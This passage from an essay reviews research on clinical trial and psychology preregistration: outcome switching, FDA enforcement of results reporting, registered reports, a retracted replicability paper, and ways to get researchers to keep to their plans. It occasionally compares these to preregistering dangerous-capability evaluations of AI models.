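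Twenty teams of trialists also replied to the 23 published letters. In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues judged that nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements. They were assessing their own critics, so their verdict should be read with some caution. The best reply came from a team that had compared drugs for resistant high blood pressure. It said it had fixed its analysis plan before *unblinding*, when researchers learn which patients got which treatment. Researchers who do not know which group did better cannot easily choose outcomes that make the drug look good. COMPare answered that CONSORT requires researchers to declare any change made after the trial starts, and that this trial had several conflicting sets of outcomes on record from about the same time. I think the team's defence deserves more credit than COMPare gave it on the risk of bias, but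 it does not excuse the failure to disclose. It is also of little use to someone testing an AI model, who normally sees the scores as they come in.

Another team objected to how COMPare counted outcomes. The team had measured depression and anxiety at several dates without registering the dates, and COMPare recorded 21 undeclared outcomes. Counting each date separately follows CONSORT and removes an opportunity to report only the best one. But this team had reported every date it measured, so the count of 21 makes the paper look worse than it was. The 13 trials with a missing primary outcome are stronger evidence of a problem than the 365 added outcomes.

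### The legal duty to post results

The most a journal can do is refuse a paper, which doesn't affect a company that never submits one. US law tries to address this by requiring the responsible party, usually the sponsor, to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the trial's *primary completion date*, roughly when researchers collect the last data on the primary outcome. Sponsors can sometimes get extensions. The requirement covers most trials of drugs and medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, but excludes Phase 1 trials (the earliest safety trials in people) and small feasibility studies of devices.

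In April 2026, the FDA announced that 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to fall under the law and past their deadline had no results on the site. The agency didn't say which years this covered. Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month* cited October 2023 figures from an independent tracker that put compliance at 77.7 percent, or 15,095 of 19,429 trials. The two percentages are probably based on different definitions, so they don't show that compliance has fallen.

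The FDA has hardly used its power to punish. It first sends a "pre-notice", which gives the recipient 30 days to act before a further review. It can then send a formal notice and, after another 30 days, seek fines of up to $10,000 a day, adjusted for inflation. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counted 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) found no fines in the previous five years, and Public Citizen wrote in 2023 that there had never been one. When campaigners petitioned for tougher enforcement, the agency agreed to publish its pre-notices but declined to commit to fines (Citeline, *Clinical Trial Reporting*).

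In March 2026 the FDA took a milder approach on a larger scale, sending reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. It has also kept sending a few individual letters. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported that Duchesnay and Addex received theirs in October.

The Duchesnay case gives some idea of how results go unreported. The company had tested a drug for nausea in pregnant adolescents. According to the FDA's pre-notice of March 2026, it had entered results into the registry's system as recently as June 2022 but never completed the submission. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, says companies "far too often" suppress unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, who are lawyers in this field, more often see missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible. Lawyers have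 reason to be charitable to sponsors, but an entry left unfinished for almost four years looks more like neglect than concealment, though the effect on a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug is much the same.

Even so, the law seems to have done some good. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that 46 percent of 1,091 university trials had posted results, and contrasts this with 77 percent for trials under a federal mandate. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors*, a study of trials of one class of diabetes drugs, found posted results for 110 of the 124 trials legally required to post them (89 percent) and 177 of the other 687 (26 percent). Trials under the law also differ from the rest in other ways that could affect these comparisons. In the diabetes study, for instance, industry-funded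 trials had posted results about four times as often as others. But differences in who runs the trials are unlikely to explain all of a gap this large.

Individual warnings may work even better. By July 2023 the FDA had sent five formal notices, and Public Citizen reports that four of the recipients had dealt with the problem. Five is a very small sample, and the FDA may have picked cases it expected to win. But if the effect is real, the agency could get many more trial results reported by sending more notices, at little cost.

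### When the hoped-for result is safety

Most of this evidence concerns whether a drug works. When sponsors test for side effects, they hope to find nothing, as AI developers do when they test for dangerous capabilities. Fewer researchers have audited how trials handle side effects, but some of their findings are more clearly one-sided than the evidence on outcomes in general.

Hartung, Zarin and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting Discrepancies Between the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database and Peer-Reviewed Publications*, compared the registry results of 110 trials with the journal articles on the same trials. In 38 trials, the two sources gave different numbers of people with a *serious adverse event*, such as one that puts a patient in hospital. The registry had the higher number in 33 of those 38, whereas random errors should have made it higher only about half the time. In trials where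 the registry listed serious adverse events, eleven articles didn't mention them at all and five said there had been none.

The registry has a fixed format for reporting adverse events in a table, while an author has more freedom to choose which harms to mention in an article. Some of the omissions may be defensible, since a patient in a drug trial can break a leg for reasons unrelated to the drug. But a sponsor shouldn't decide which harms are unrelated after seeing which group had more of them.

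In *Benefits and harms in clinical trials of duloxetine* (2014), Maund, Tendal and colleagues compared journal articles and registry reports on trials of this antidepressant with the *clinical study reports*, the very long documents that companies prepare for regulators. The clinical study reports contained a great deal of information on harms that was missing from both the journal articles and the registry reports.

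Researchers can also demote a safety outcome. The TARG review describes a trial that used focused ultrasound on the brain to treat tremor. The registered primary outcome was the severity of complications, and effectiveness was secondary, but the paper reported improvement in hand tremor as the primary outcome. COMPare found a milder case in the hepatitis C trial that confused the New England Journal's editors. The researchers had registered the number of patients who stopped treatment because of side effects as one of two primary outcomes, but the paper reported it as secondary. Only one patient of 624 had stopped, so the change misled nobody about the danger. Even so, it suggests that readers can't rely on a registered safety outcome staying prominent when the results are bad.

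The logic of a *non-inferiority trial* is closer to that of safety testing. The trial aims to show that a new treatment, which may be cheaper or easier to take, is not unacceptably worse than an existing one. The researchers first choose a *margin*, the largest loss of benefit they would accept. The trial succeeds only if the whole confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

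Suppose the old drug cures 80 percent of 200 patients and the new one cures 76 percent of another 200. The new drug looks 4 points worse, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 12 points worse to 4 points better. The trial fails with a margin of 10 points, because a loss of 12 is still plausible, but succeeds with a margin of 15. A larger trial can meet the stricter margin with the same cure rates, since with 600 patients in each group the interval would run from about 9 points worse to 1 point better.

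All of this depends on fixing the margin before seeing the data. Otherwise, a researcher could determine the verdict by choosing between 10 and 15.

Trialists seem to have been careless about the noninferiority margin. Gopal, Desai and colleagues (2015), in *Reporting of Noninferiority Trials in ClinicalTrials.gov and Corresponding Publications*, found that researchers seldom gave the margin when they first registered a trial. Dekkers, Cevallos and colleagues (2015) compared the margins in protocols with those in the published papers, and found the reporting incomplete and inconsistent. An outsider with only the registry entry therefore usually couldn't have caught researchers widening a margin to rescue a failed trial, though neither study shows that this happened often. The TARG review has no separate category for margins, so there is no pooled figure for how often they change.

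A fixed margin also doesn't protect against a badly run trial. If many patients in both groups forget to take their pills, the two drugs will look alike and the new one may pass. The equivalent in an AI evaluation is weak elicitation.

### What a regulator can see

The COMPare team could identify missing outcomes but seldom their results, whereas the FDA can often identify both. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must file its trial protocols with the agency before testing the drug on people there, and later submit the results of its trials, including the failed ones, with detailed data. FDA statisticians then run the planned analysis themselves. The agency publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves.

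*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used those reviews to compare the FDA's verdicts on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with more than 12,000 patients, with the matching journal articles. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of them were published. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 had no article, three had an article that agreed with the FDA, and 11 had an article that presented the trial as a success.

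Judging by the journals, 94 percent of the trials were positive, but the FDA counted 51 percent as positive. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the full set of trials.

The 11 misleading articles are the clearest examples of outcome switching in this literature. In each, the planned primary outcome had failed to reach significance, and the article presented another result as if it were the main one. Nine of the 11 left out the planned result. An auditor with only a registry would have noticed the omission, but Turner's team could also tell that the missing result was not significant.

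Most of these trials predate the journals' registration rule and the law on results, so the figures describe medicine without public registration. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA had again judged half of them positive. Of the 15 negative trials, seven had an article that reported them as negative, compared with about one in ten before. Six had no article and two had a misleading one. Registration may have contributed to this improvement, but so may the new law or the embarrassment that followed the first study. Data on one class of drugs, with no comparison group, can't separate these effects.

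Unlike a journal, the FDA has both the trial's plan and its data, and it can refuse approval. Vedula, Bero and colleagues (2009), in *Outcome Reporting in Industry-Sponsored Trials of Gabapentin for Off-Label Use*, studied trials of an epilepsy drug for conditions, such as migraine, that the FDA had not approved it to treat. The researchers got the company's internal protocols and reports through a lawsuit. In eight of the 12 published trials, the primary outcome in the article differed from the one in the protocol. Because they had the plan and the company's own results, the researchers could expose the switching without any power to refuse approval.

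Neither the data nor the plan would have been enough alone. Someone with only the data could try many analyses and find that some are less flattering, but couldn't tell which one the company had promised. Someone with only the plan would be in COMPare's position, unable to run the promised analysis.

The FDA's power to refuse approval matters mostly because it gets companies to hand over their protocols and data, since they can't sell the drug otherwise. The gabapentin researchers, who had no such power, needed a court to get access. The power has limits, since the FDA can approve a drug based on two good trials even if others failed, and it didn't stop companies from publishing the misleading antidepressant articles.

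The FDA's hold on a company also changes once the drug is on sale. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, reported in September that hundreds of required studies were behind schedule. In July, RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, described a more encouraging study, which found that companies had completed their follow-up studies for nearly nine in ten drugs approved with such conditions and had published most of the results. Both findings can be true, because a late study may still finish, and the second figure covers only conditions set at the time of approval. But patients take the drug in the meantime without knowing the results. This seems a good reason to ask for the important tests before release, for both drugs and AI models.

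The antidepressant record also shows that a regulator can know about a problem for years without the public finding out. FDA reviewers had seen the failed trials, often long before 2008, while doctors relied on the journals. Turner's team used the FDA's published reviews to correct the picture, but could do so only for approved drugs. The agency has traditionally disclosed much less about drugs it rejected, though that has begun to change. Studna (2026), in *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development*, reports that the agency's priorities include disclosing "complete response letters", in which it tells a company why it won't approve a drug in its present form.

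## Whether registration changes published results

Turner's team could show how journals had distorted the antidepressant trials because the FDA had a full record of them. Few fields have such a record, so researchers usually just compare how often registered and unregistered studies report positive results. If registration stops people from hiding or rewriting disappointing results, registered studies should report positive results less often. Comparisons so far have found anything from a gap of about 50 percentage points to no gap.

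### Large differences

The widest gap is between registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist, and ordinary papers. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers.

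The 96 percent figure is suspicious even without the comparison. Researchers often aim for 80 percent *power*, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size if it exists. If every hypothesis in psychology were true, studies with that much power would still support only about 80 percent of them. Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as positive, which raises the 96 percent figure somewhat, but they did the same for the registered reports.

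Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, repeated the comparison in sport and exercise science. They found only ten registered reports with a hypothesis, which they compared with 59 ordinary articles from the same journals and years. The first hypothesis was supported in 70 percent of the registered reports and 86 percent of the ordinary articles. With so few papers, that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.095). Across all hypotheses, the figures were 54 and 79 percent (p < 0.001). The second result may be weaker than its p-value suggests, because hypotheses from the same paper tend to succeed or fail together, and the 41 hypotheses in registered reports came from just ten papers.

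O'Mahony's (2023) doctoral thesis at Cardiff, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, used a much larger sample, matching each of 170 registered reports from psychology, health and related fields with two ordinary papers. The registered reports again supported their hypotheses less often. O'Mahony also looked for HARKing in 12 papers of each kind, and found some in the ordinary papers but none in the registered reports. Twelve is a small number, but one would expect this result because the journal already has a registered report's hypothesis on file.

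Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had been registered before publication, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, all of which had been, only two (8 percent) did.

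Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations. The later trials didn't face tougher comparisons, since about 60 percent of trials in both periods used a placebo. Journals' preference for positive results can't explain much, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome at the end of the trial, the success rate might have been close to that of the earlier trials.

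Two details in their tables weaken the case for registration, though. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so the researchers must have registered them partway through. Late registration could still have stopped them from switching outcomes at the end, but it isn't full preregistration. Trials that found a significant reduction in deaths, an outcome researchers can hardly redefine, also became rarer, falling from five to at most one. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but they fit another explanation that Kaplan and Irvin take seriously, that ordinary heart care had improved and left new treatments less to add. They do not claim that registration caused the change.

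### Small differences and none

Ordinary preregistration, with no promise of publication, has a weaker record. Van den Akker's team took 193 psychology studies that had won a badge or prize for preregistering, and paired each with an unregistered study from the same year that cited much of the same literature. The team deliberately excluded registered reports. On average, 69 percent of results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68 percent in the unregistered ones. The preregistered studies had slightly smaller effects, but chance could explain that difference.

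As with a null result in a safety test, we should ask how large an effect this null result could have missed. If 68 percent of results are positive without registration, the team's 99 percent confidence interval corresponds to a rate of about 55 to 79 percent with registration. So the study rules out anything like the 52-point gap for registered reports, but registration could still lower the rate by ten points.

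The team also had to measure the two groups differently. For the registered studies, it used the results for registered hypotheses. The unregistered studies had no registered hypotheses, so it used nearly every result that their authors hadn't labelled as exploratory or as a check. Many of those results were probably minor ones that nobody had much reason to make look better, and including them would make the reporting in unregistered studies look more honest than it was.

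Two earlier comparisons in psychology, by Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) and Toth and colleagues (2021), grouped registered reports with ordinary preregistrations and found gaps of 15 and 18 points. One would expect intermediate gaps if registered reports accounted for most of the difference, although Schäfer and Schwarz found similar effect sizes in both kinds of registered study.

Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, examined 2,006 sports science articles from 2024. Among papers with a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 45.5 percent of the registered papers and 56.7 percent of the unregistered ones. Bennett and colleagues call this difference negligible because Cramér's V, a measure of association, was only 0.07. But V is low partly because there were so few registered papers, 134 against 1,072. The same percentages in two groups of equal size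 would give a V of about 0.11. Bennett and colleagues had also assumed, when planning the study, that a gap of about ten percentage points would matter in practice, and the gap they found was 11 points.

It is less clear that registration caused that gap. Of the 134 registered papers, 69 percent had either no hypothesis in the registration (80 papers) or a different one from the article (13 papers). A registration without a hypothesis can't stop researchers from inventing one later. Many of the registered studies may also have been clinical trials, since eight of the 19 journals required registration for those, and clinical trials could have a lower success rate for reasons unrelated to registration. Twelve registered papers left out a hypothesis that was in the registration, and in seven of them the results had not supported it.

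Research in economics suggests that the content of a registration may matter. The American Economic Association's registry for randomised trials lets researchers attach a detailed analysis plan but doesn't require one. In *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading journals. They counted 83 of the articles as preregistered, 44 with an analysis plan and 39 without.

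One of their methods, the *caliper test*, compares the number of results just on either side of the significance threshold. There is no natural reason for p = 0.049 to be more common than p = 0.051, so an excess of barely significant results suggests that researchers have been p-hacking or that journals have been rejecting results that just missed the threshold. Brodeur and colleagues found no clear difference between registered and unregistered trials on this test. They also estimated that significant results were 1.65 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones for registered trials, and 1.67 times as likely for unregistered trials.

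Among the registered trials, however, the ratio was 1.38 for those with an analysis plan and 2.09 for those without. Results near the 5 percent threshold were about ten percentage points less likely to be statistically significant if the trial had a plan.

The ratio for unregistered trials, 1.67, falls between those for the two kinds of registered trial. If analysis plans make published results less biased, then registering without a plan would seem to make them more biased than not registering at all, which is hard to believe. It seems likelier that different sorts of researchers, or projects, ended up in each group. In the caliper test, too, trials with plans did better than other registered trials but no better than unregistered ones. Brodeur and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory. They also warn that the benefit might not last if journals made plans compulsory, and people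 who write a plan only because they have to may well write a worse one.

"Preregistering Dangerous Capability Evaluations" cites two studies of medicine with different results. Fang and Humphreys (2015) found no change in the pattern of p-values near the significance thresholds after medical journals began to require registration. Oostrom (2022) found that registration requirements reduced the bias that comes with drug company sponsorship, a situation closer to that of an AI developer.

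| Comparison | Kind of registration | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues, psychology | Registered report | 44% | 96% |
| Tsai and colleagues, sport and exercise science, first hypothesis | Registered report | 70% | 86% |
| Kaplan and Irvin, heart trials | Registry entry before publication | 8% | 57% |
| Bennett and colleagues, sports science | Any, often without a hypothesis | 45.5% | 56.7% |
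| Van den Akker's team, psychology | Preregistration with a badge or prize | 69% | 68% |

The share of positive results ranges from 57 to 96 percent even among unregistered studies, partly because the teams defined a positive result differently. Bennett and colleagues counted only full support. Adding papers with partial support brings their figures to 72 percent for registered papers and 85 percent for unregistered ones. The 72 percent is very close to what Tsai and colleagues found for registered reports in a similar field, so the contrast between registered reports and ordinary preregistration is clearer in psychology than in sports science.

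### Why registered reports have fewer positive results

Supporters of registered reports usually attribute their lower rate of positive results to the promise of publication, which gives authors less need for a positive result. Scheel and colleagues consider this a plausible reason. The comparison of 193 pairs also fits this explanation, because the registered studies in those pairs had a plan but no promise of publication, and they reported as many positive results as the unregistered ones.

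Ordinary publishing can produce a gap almost as large. In the antidepressant trials, the success rate in the journals was 43 percentage points higher than the FDA's. Riskier hypotheses can't explain that gap, because both rates come from the same set of trials.

Leaving negative studies unpublished probably doesn't fully explain why 96 percent of the published papers are positive. Suppose 44 percent of ordinary psychology studies also succeed, and authors describe every result honestly. A positive study would then need to be about 30 times as likely to be published as a negative one. It seems more plausible that authors also report some of their failures as successes, as they did in 11 of the antidepressant articles.

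Registered reports also let reviewers criticise the methods while there is still time to fix them. *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), from the nonprofit Center for Open Science, which promotes the format, describes a study co-led by Courtney Soderberg. In it, 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers on 19 criteria, judging the question and the methods before reading the results. Registered reports averaged higher on all 19 criteria, with substantial leads on rigour of methods, rigour of analysis and overall quality.

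This is good evidence that the format is associated with better research, but better methods don't necessarily produce fewer positive results. A larger sample makes a study more likely to confirm a true hypothesis, and tighter controls reduce positive results mainly by removing false ones. Early criticism can therefore explain much of the gap only if many of the positive results in ordinary papers are wrong.

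Another possibility is that authors save their riskier ideas for registered reports, since the journal will publish a failure too. Soderberg's raters also scored the novelty of each research question. Registered reports scored only slightly higher, and the true difference could be zero. If authors were saving riskier ideas for the format, one might expect a clearer difference. However, novelty is an imperfect measure of risk, because a familiar hypothesis can still be unlikely. It would be better to show experts the plans from both kinds of paper and ask them to predict the results.

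Registered reports may also include more replications, perhaps of findings that the researchers doubt. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, a large project published in *Nature*, tried to replicate 164 papers from 2009 to 2018 and succeeded for about 49 percent of them. If all 71 registered reports in Scheel and colleagues' sample had been replications with the same odds, about half would have succeeded, which is close to the 44 percent observed. If only some were, replication can't explain the whole gap unless the researchers chose unusually doubtful findings. This explanation also partly depends on the bias it is meant to replace, because replications presumably fail so often due to too many false positives in the original papers.

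Registered reports may also attract more careful researchers, who might report more failures in any format. Half of the comparison papers in Soderberg's study had the same lead authors as the registered reports, which reduces this problem for the quality ratings. O'Mahony found few differences in author demographics. But the same person can choose a different format for each study, sending an experiment with a predictable outcome to an ordinary journal and registering one with an uncertain outcome. Ruling that out would require a trial that randomly assigned studies to formats.

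The promise of publication still looks like the best explanation for a large part of the gap. The rules of a registered report add two things to an ordinary preregistration, early review and this promise, and only the promise clearly leads to more published null results. However, *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a review of the research in psychology, describes the evidence as limited and suggests that the benefits may depend on how well journals carry out the reviews.

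### A retracted paper on replicability

A low rate of positive results is only indirect evidence that a literature is accurate. A more direct test is whether registered findings replicate, and for a while one prominent paper seemed to show that they do. In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2024) described a project in which four laboratories tested 16 new effects with large samples, preregistration and open methods, and then tried to replicate them. They reported that 86 percent of the replication attempts succeeded. The Center for Open Science, whose director co-wrote the paper, announced it in *the reforms are working* as a demonstration that low replicability is not inevitable.

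The paper stated that "all confirmatory tests, replications and analyses were preregistered". Bak-Coleman and Devezer, in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, showed that this was not true of the analyses behind the paper's title. The project had set out to test the "decline effect", the idea that merely studying a phenomenon can make it weaker. The data didn't support this. The researchers put most of the planned analysis in the supplement and wrote the article about replicability instead, using measures they had not preregistered.

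Those measures were also generous. A replication counted as a success if it was significant in the predicted direction, even if it disagreed with the first laboratory's own confirmatory test. The measures also included laboratories' replications of their own findings.

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman looked through the project's public files in *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023) and found analysis plans from 2018 and 2019, neither of which appeared to describe the main analysis. Hullman later served as a reviewer in *Nature Human Behaviour*'s investigation, which lasted more than seven months and ended with the journal retracting the paper. *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (Hullman, 2024) quotes the reasons in the retraction notice, which include misstated hypotheses, the missing preregistration, incomplete reporting, and the choice of outcome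 measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data".

This is close to a textbook case of outcome switching, and the authors included Nosek and Ebersole, who had explained its dangers in *The Preregistration Revolution*. That doesn't mean anybody intended to mislead. The paper had 17 authors, and each could easily have assumed that another had checked the plan. One reply to Hullman's post pointed out that a great many published papers have similar faults and that journals almost never retract them. That seems right, but few of those papers were presented as evidence that preregistration works.

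The retraction removes what looked like some of the most direct evidence that registered findings replicate better than others. It doesn't show that they replicate no better, or that the 16 effects are false. It also shows that a claim of preregistration can spread before anyone checks it. Although the paper linked to its registration, it took two outside critics to establish that the main analysis wasn't in it.

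### When a null result is the convenient one

In psychology, a fall in positive results from 96 to 44 percent is encouraging because it corrects a known bias toward positive results. But a null result can still be wrong, since a careless experiment with a tiny sample will usually produce one too.

An AI developer testing for dangerous capabilities usually hopes for a null result, meaning that the test finds none. If null results became more common after a registration scheme was introduced, models might be safer, or developers might have registered weak tests and run them as registered. Judging the scheme by its share of null results, as one might judge registered reports, could therefore favor the developers who tested least thoroughly.

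The evidence about incentives applies better to dangerous capability evaluations. Writing down a plan seems to have changed published results less than removing the reward for a particular result. For a developer, the reward is being able to release the model, and no regulator or outside reviewer could sensibly promise to allow release whatever the tests find. A developer could promise to publish the results whatever they are. That would make bad results harder to hide, but it wouldn't make anyone search for them more thoroughly.

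In the 193 pairs, the registered studies were more likely to base their sample size on a power calculation (55 percent against 23 percent), and their median sample was 216 rather than 116. A study would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about 42 percent of the time with 116 people and about 16 percent of the time with 216. Registration might not explain the whole difference, since researchers who register may be more careful to begin with. But psychologists already have a reason to want larger samples, while developers have a reason to avoid them, so a commitment made in advance could matter more for developers.

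## Tests of ways to make researchers keep to their plans

Researchers have counted deviations far more often than they have tried to prevent them. Of the audits pooled in *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications*, only COMPare tried to get discrepancies corrected, which it did by writing letters to journals. A few teams have since tested remedies. General reminders seem to do very little. Having someone else compare the plan with the paper and ask the authors about particular discrepancies seems to work better, though the gains have been modest.

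### Whether reviewers look at the plan

Peer reviewers and editors rarely seem to compare a preregistered study with its plan. The publisher PLOS began printing reviews alongside its articles in 2019, so outsiders can check. *Some Data Indicating that Editors and Reviewers Do Not Check Preregistrations* examined the review histories of 201 preregistered PLOS articles. At least one editor or reviewer mentioned the preregistration for 43 percent of the articles, opened it for 14 percent, and commented on how it related to the paper for 10 percent.

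Since each article had several editors and reviewers, the rates for individuals are lower. Of 689 editors and reviewers, 18 percent mentioned the plan, 5 percent reported opening it and 3 percent discussed how it related to the paper. (Bennett and colleagues cite this study for 18 percent of reviewers or editors mentioning the plan and 10 percent comparing it with the paper, but the 10 percent is a share of articles.)

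These figures are minimums, because some reviewers may have read a plan, found nothing wrong and not mentioned it. But they are far below the rate that editors report for themselves. Willroth and Atherton (2024) sent a survey to 170 editors of psychology journals, and the 34 who answered said they checked adherence to the plan 65 percent of the time on average. Editors who care about preregistration were probably more likely to answer.

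*Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process* (Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud, 2013) surveyed 676 people who had recently reviewed a clinical trial. Only a third had looked at the trial's registry entry. Most of the others said it was difficult or inconvenient to get to. Of the reviewers who found a discrepancy between the entry and the paper, 89 percent mentioned it in their review and 20 percent advised the editor against accepting the paper.

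### Sending reviewers the registry entry

If inconvenience is the obstacle, journals could send reviewers the information. Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) tested this in a randomised trial at 13 medical journals. The journals all began with their usual review process, then switched in random order to sending reviewers a data sheet. The sheet gave the dates of registration and enrolment and the primary outcome listed on the registry when enrolment began. The reviewers did not know they were in a study.

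The data sheet made no detectable difference. Among published trials, 27 of 68 with the sheet (40 percent) reported a primary outcome that matched a clear one registered before enrolment, compared with 40 of 105 without it (38 percent). Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the sheet lowered this share by 6 percentage points, with a 90 percent confidence interval from a 27-point decrease to a 15-point increase. The sheet could therefore still have helped somewhat.

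This test was hard to pass because reviewers can't fix a late registration. Jones and colleagues report that only 117 of the 173 published trials had been registered before enrolment. Of those, 67 (57 percent) published a matching outcome. The sheet could have fixed some of the other 50, but for the 56 trials registered late or not at all, an editor could only have rejected the paper. Editors accepted unregistered trials less often, but acceptance did not clearly differ between trials registered late and those registered on time.

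### A reviewer with one job

The data sheet left reviewers to decide whether to make the comparison and what to do about any discrepancies. The TARG group gave journals an extra reviewer whose only job was to compare the plan with the manuscript. *Discrepancy review* (2022) describes a feasibility study with 18 manuscripts submitted to *Nicotine and Tobacco Research* and three submitted to the *European Journal of Personality*. For each manuscript, the reviewer listed the discrepancies item by item and suggested how the authors could remove or disclose them. The group asked editors not to let the list affect whether they published the manuscript.

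Journals accepted 12 of the 21 manuscripts, which had received 59 comments between them. The authors fully addressed 31 of the comments, partly addressed 10 and didn't address 17. The reviewer later realised that the remaining comment had been unnecessary. Three papers received 13 of the 17 unaddressed comments. One paper's authors addressed none of the comments, probably because of a misunderstanding at the journal.

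There was no control group, so some authors might have made the same changes anyway. It seems unlikely that many would have, since ordinary reviewers rarely compare the plan with the paper. More seriously, addressing comments doesn't guarantee an accurate paper. Only two of the published papers were the main report of a clinical trial. Neither had an undisclosed change to its primary outcome, but both had one in their secondary outcomes.

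The group's first method, an 18-item checklist, took a median of 105 minutes for a clinical trial entry and 210 minutes for a plan on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a website where many psychologists register. Many of the plans were too vague for the checklist. The group replaced it with eight guiding questions, which cut the medians to 28 and 50 minutes.

Two people reviewed each manuscript independently. Their reports usually identified the same major problems, but their ratings of how much the problems mattered agreed no better than chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.05 for the submitted manuscripts and −0.21 for the published ones). They settled these disagreements easily by talking, often because one had noticed something the other had missed. This is a good argument for using two checkers, even though it doubles the work.

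Persuading journals may be harder. The researchers approached 18, but only five agreed to take part and only two of those sent any manuscripts. One of the two had an editor-in-chief who belonged to the research team. The researchers also outlined a proper trial of their method. With 49 manuscripts in each arm, it could detect whether the extra reviewer cut the share of papers with a changed primary outcome from 33 to 10 percent. That would be a small and cheap trial by medical standards, but nobody seems to have published one.

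### Forms that ask for more detail

Checkers can do little with a plan that doesn't commit the researcher to anything, so another approach is to improve the plans. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* compared 52 plans written on a structured form, which had 26 questions and detailed instructions, to 53 written on a form that gave hardly any guidance. On the paper's scale from 0 to 3, the median score was 0.81 for plans on the structured form and 0.57 for the others.

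Researchers had chosen their own form, which weakens the comparison. The structured form also belonged to a competition with prizes of $1,000, and staff checked each entry for completeness, so the prize or the check may have produced the better plans. But the largest gains were on topics the form had direct questions about. Plans for drawing conclusions from a test, such as which significance level to use, scored an average of 1.08 with the structured form and 0.17 without it. Plans for missing data scored 0.76 and 0.19. Scores differed little on choices the form didn't cover, such as which software to use. A prize would presumably have encouraged people to write more about everything, so the questions themselves probably helped.

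Spitzer, Kroeger and Mueller (2026), in *Restriction of Researcher Degrees of Freedom*, studied PRP-QUANT, an even more extensive template for psychologists. The 103 plans that used it left researchers less freedom than 52 plans on the structured OSF form. Of those 103 plans, the 29 that had passed peer review were stricter than the 74 that hadn't.

Only 19 of these plans had led to articles that the team could check, and 14 of those (74 percent) had undeclared deviations. A detailed plan therefore isn't enough to make researchers follow it or say when they haven't. The result doesn't show that the template made adherence worse, because a stricter plan also makes deviations easier to spot. Better forms should still be worth having, if only because they let an auditor tell what happened.

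### Asking authors to list their deviations

Authors know their studies best and can list deviations with less effort than anyone else. In *Best Laid Plans*, Willroth and Atherton give them a standard table with one row per deviation. The author quotes the plan's original wording, describes the change, and gives its type, reason and timing. In the last column, the author explains how the change might affect a reader's interpretation of the results. A separate part of the table covers "unregistered steps", decisions the plan left open.

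One of their examples comes from their own work. They had planned to divide people's ages by ten, so that the results would show change per decade, but didn't because of a miscommunication. In the table, they explain that this affects only the units and that nobody knew the results at the time. The timing particularly helps readers judge the risk of bias. The Leibniz Institute for Psychology's *Deviation Template* is a similar online form, which authors can export and submit to an archive.

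Editors in the survey gave authors some reason to use such a table. On a scale from 1 (significant negative impact) to 5 (significant positive impact), they rated the effect of a disclosed deviation on their view of a paper at 3.3 on average, and that of a hidden deviation discovered during review at 1.3. Authors who expected somebody to check would do much better to disclose. But only 3 percent of the PLOS editors and reviewers visibly compared plan and paper, so a hidden deviation will usually go unnoticed. Willroth and Atherton didn't test whether their table leads to more disclosure. A journal could easily do so by sending the table to a random half of its authors and then auditing both halves.

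*Psychological Science*, the journal whose early badge winners Claesen and colleagues audited, has adopted the table and dropped its preregistration badge. It had awarded 296 of these badges by the end of 2022, according to its publisher, the Association for Psychological Science. Authors must now state which parts of each study they preregistered and whether they deviated, and the journal strongly encourages them to fill in the table. Reviewers and editors then consider how much any deviations or unregistered steps increase the risk of bias.

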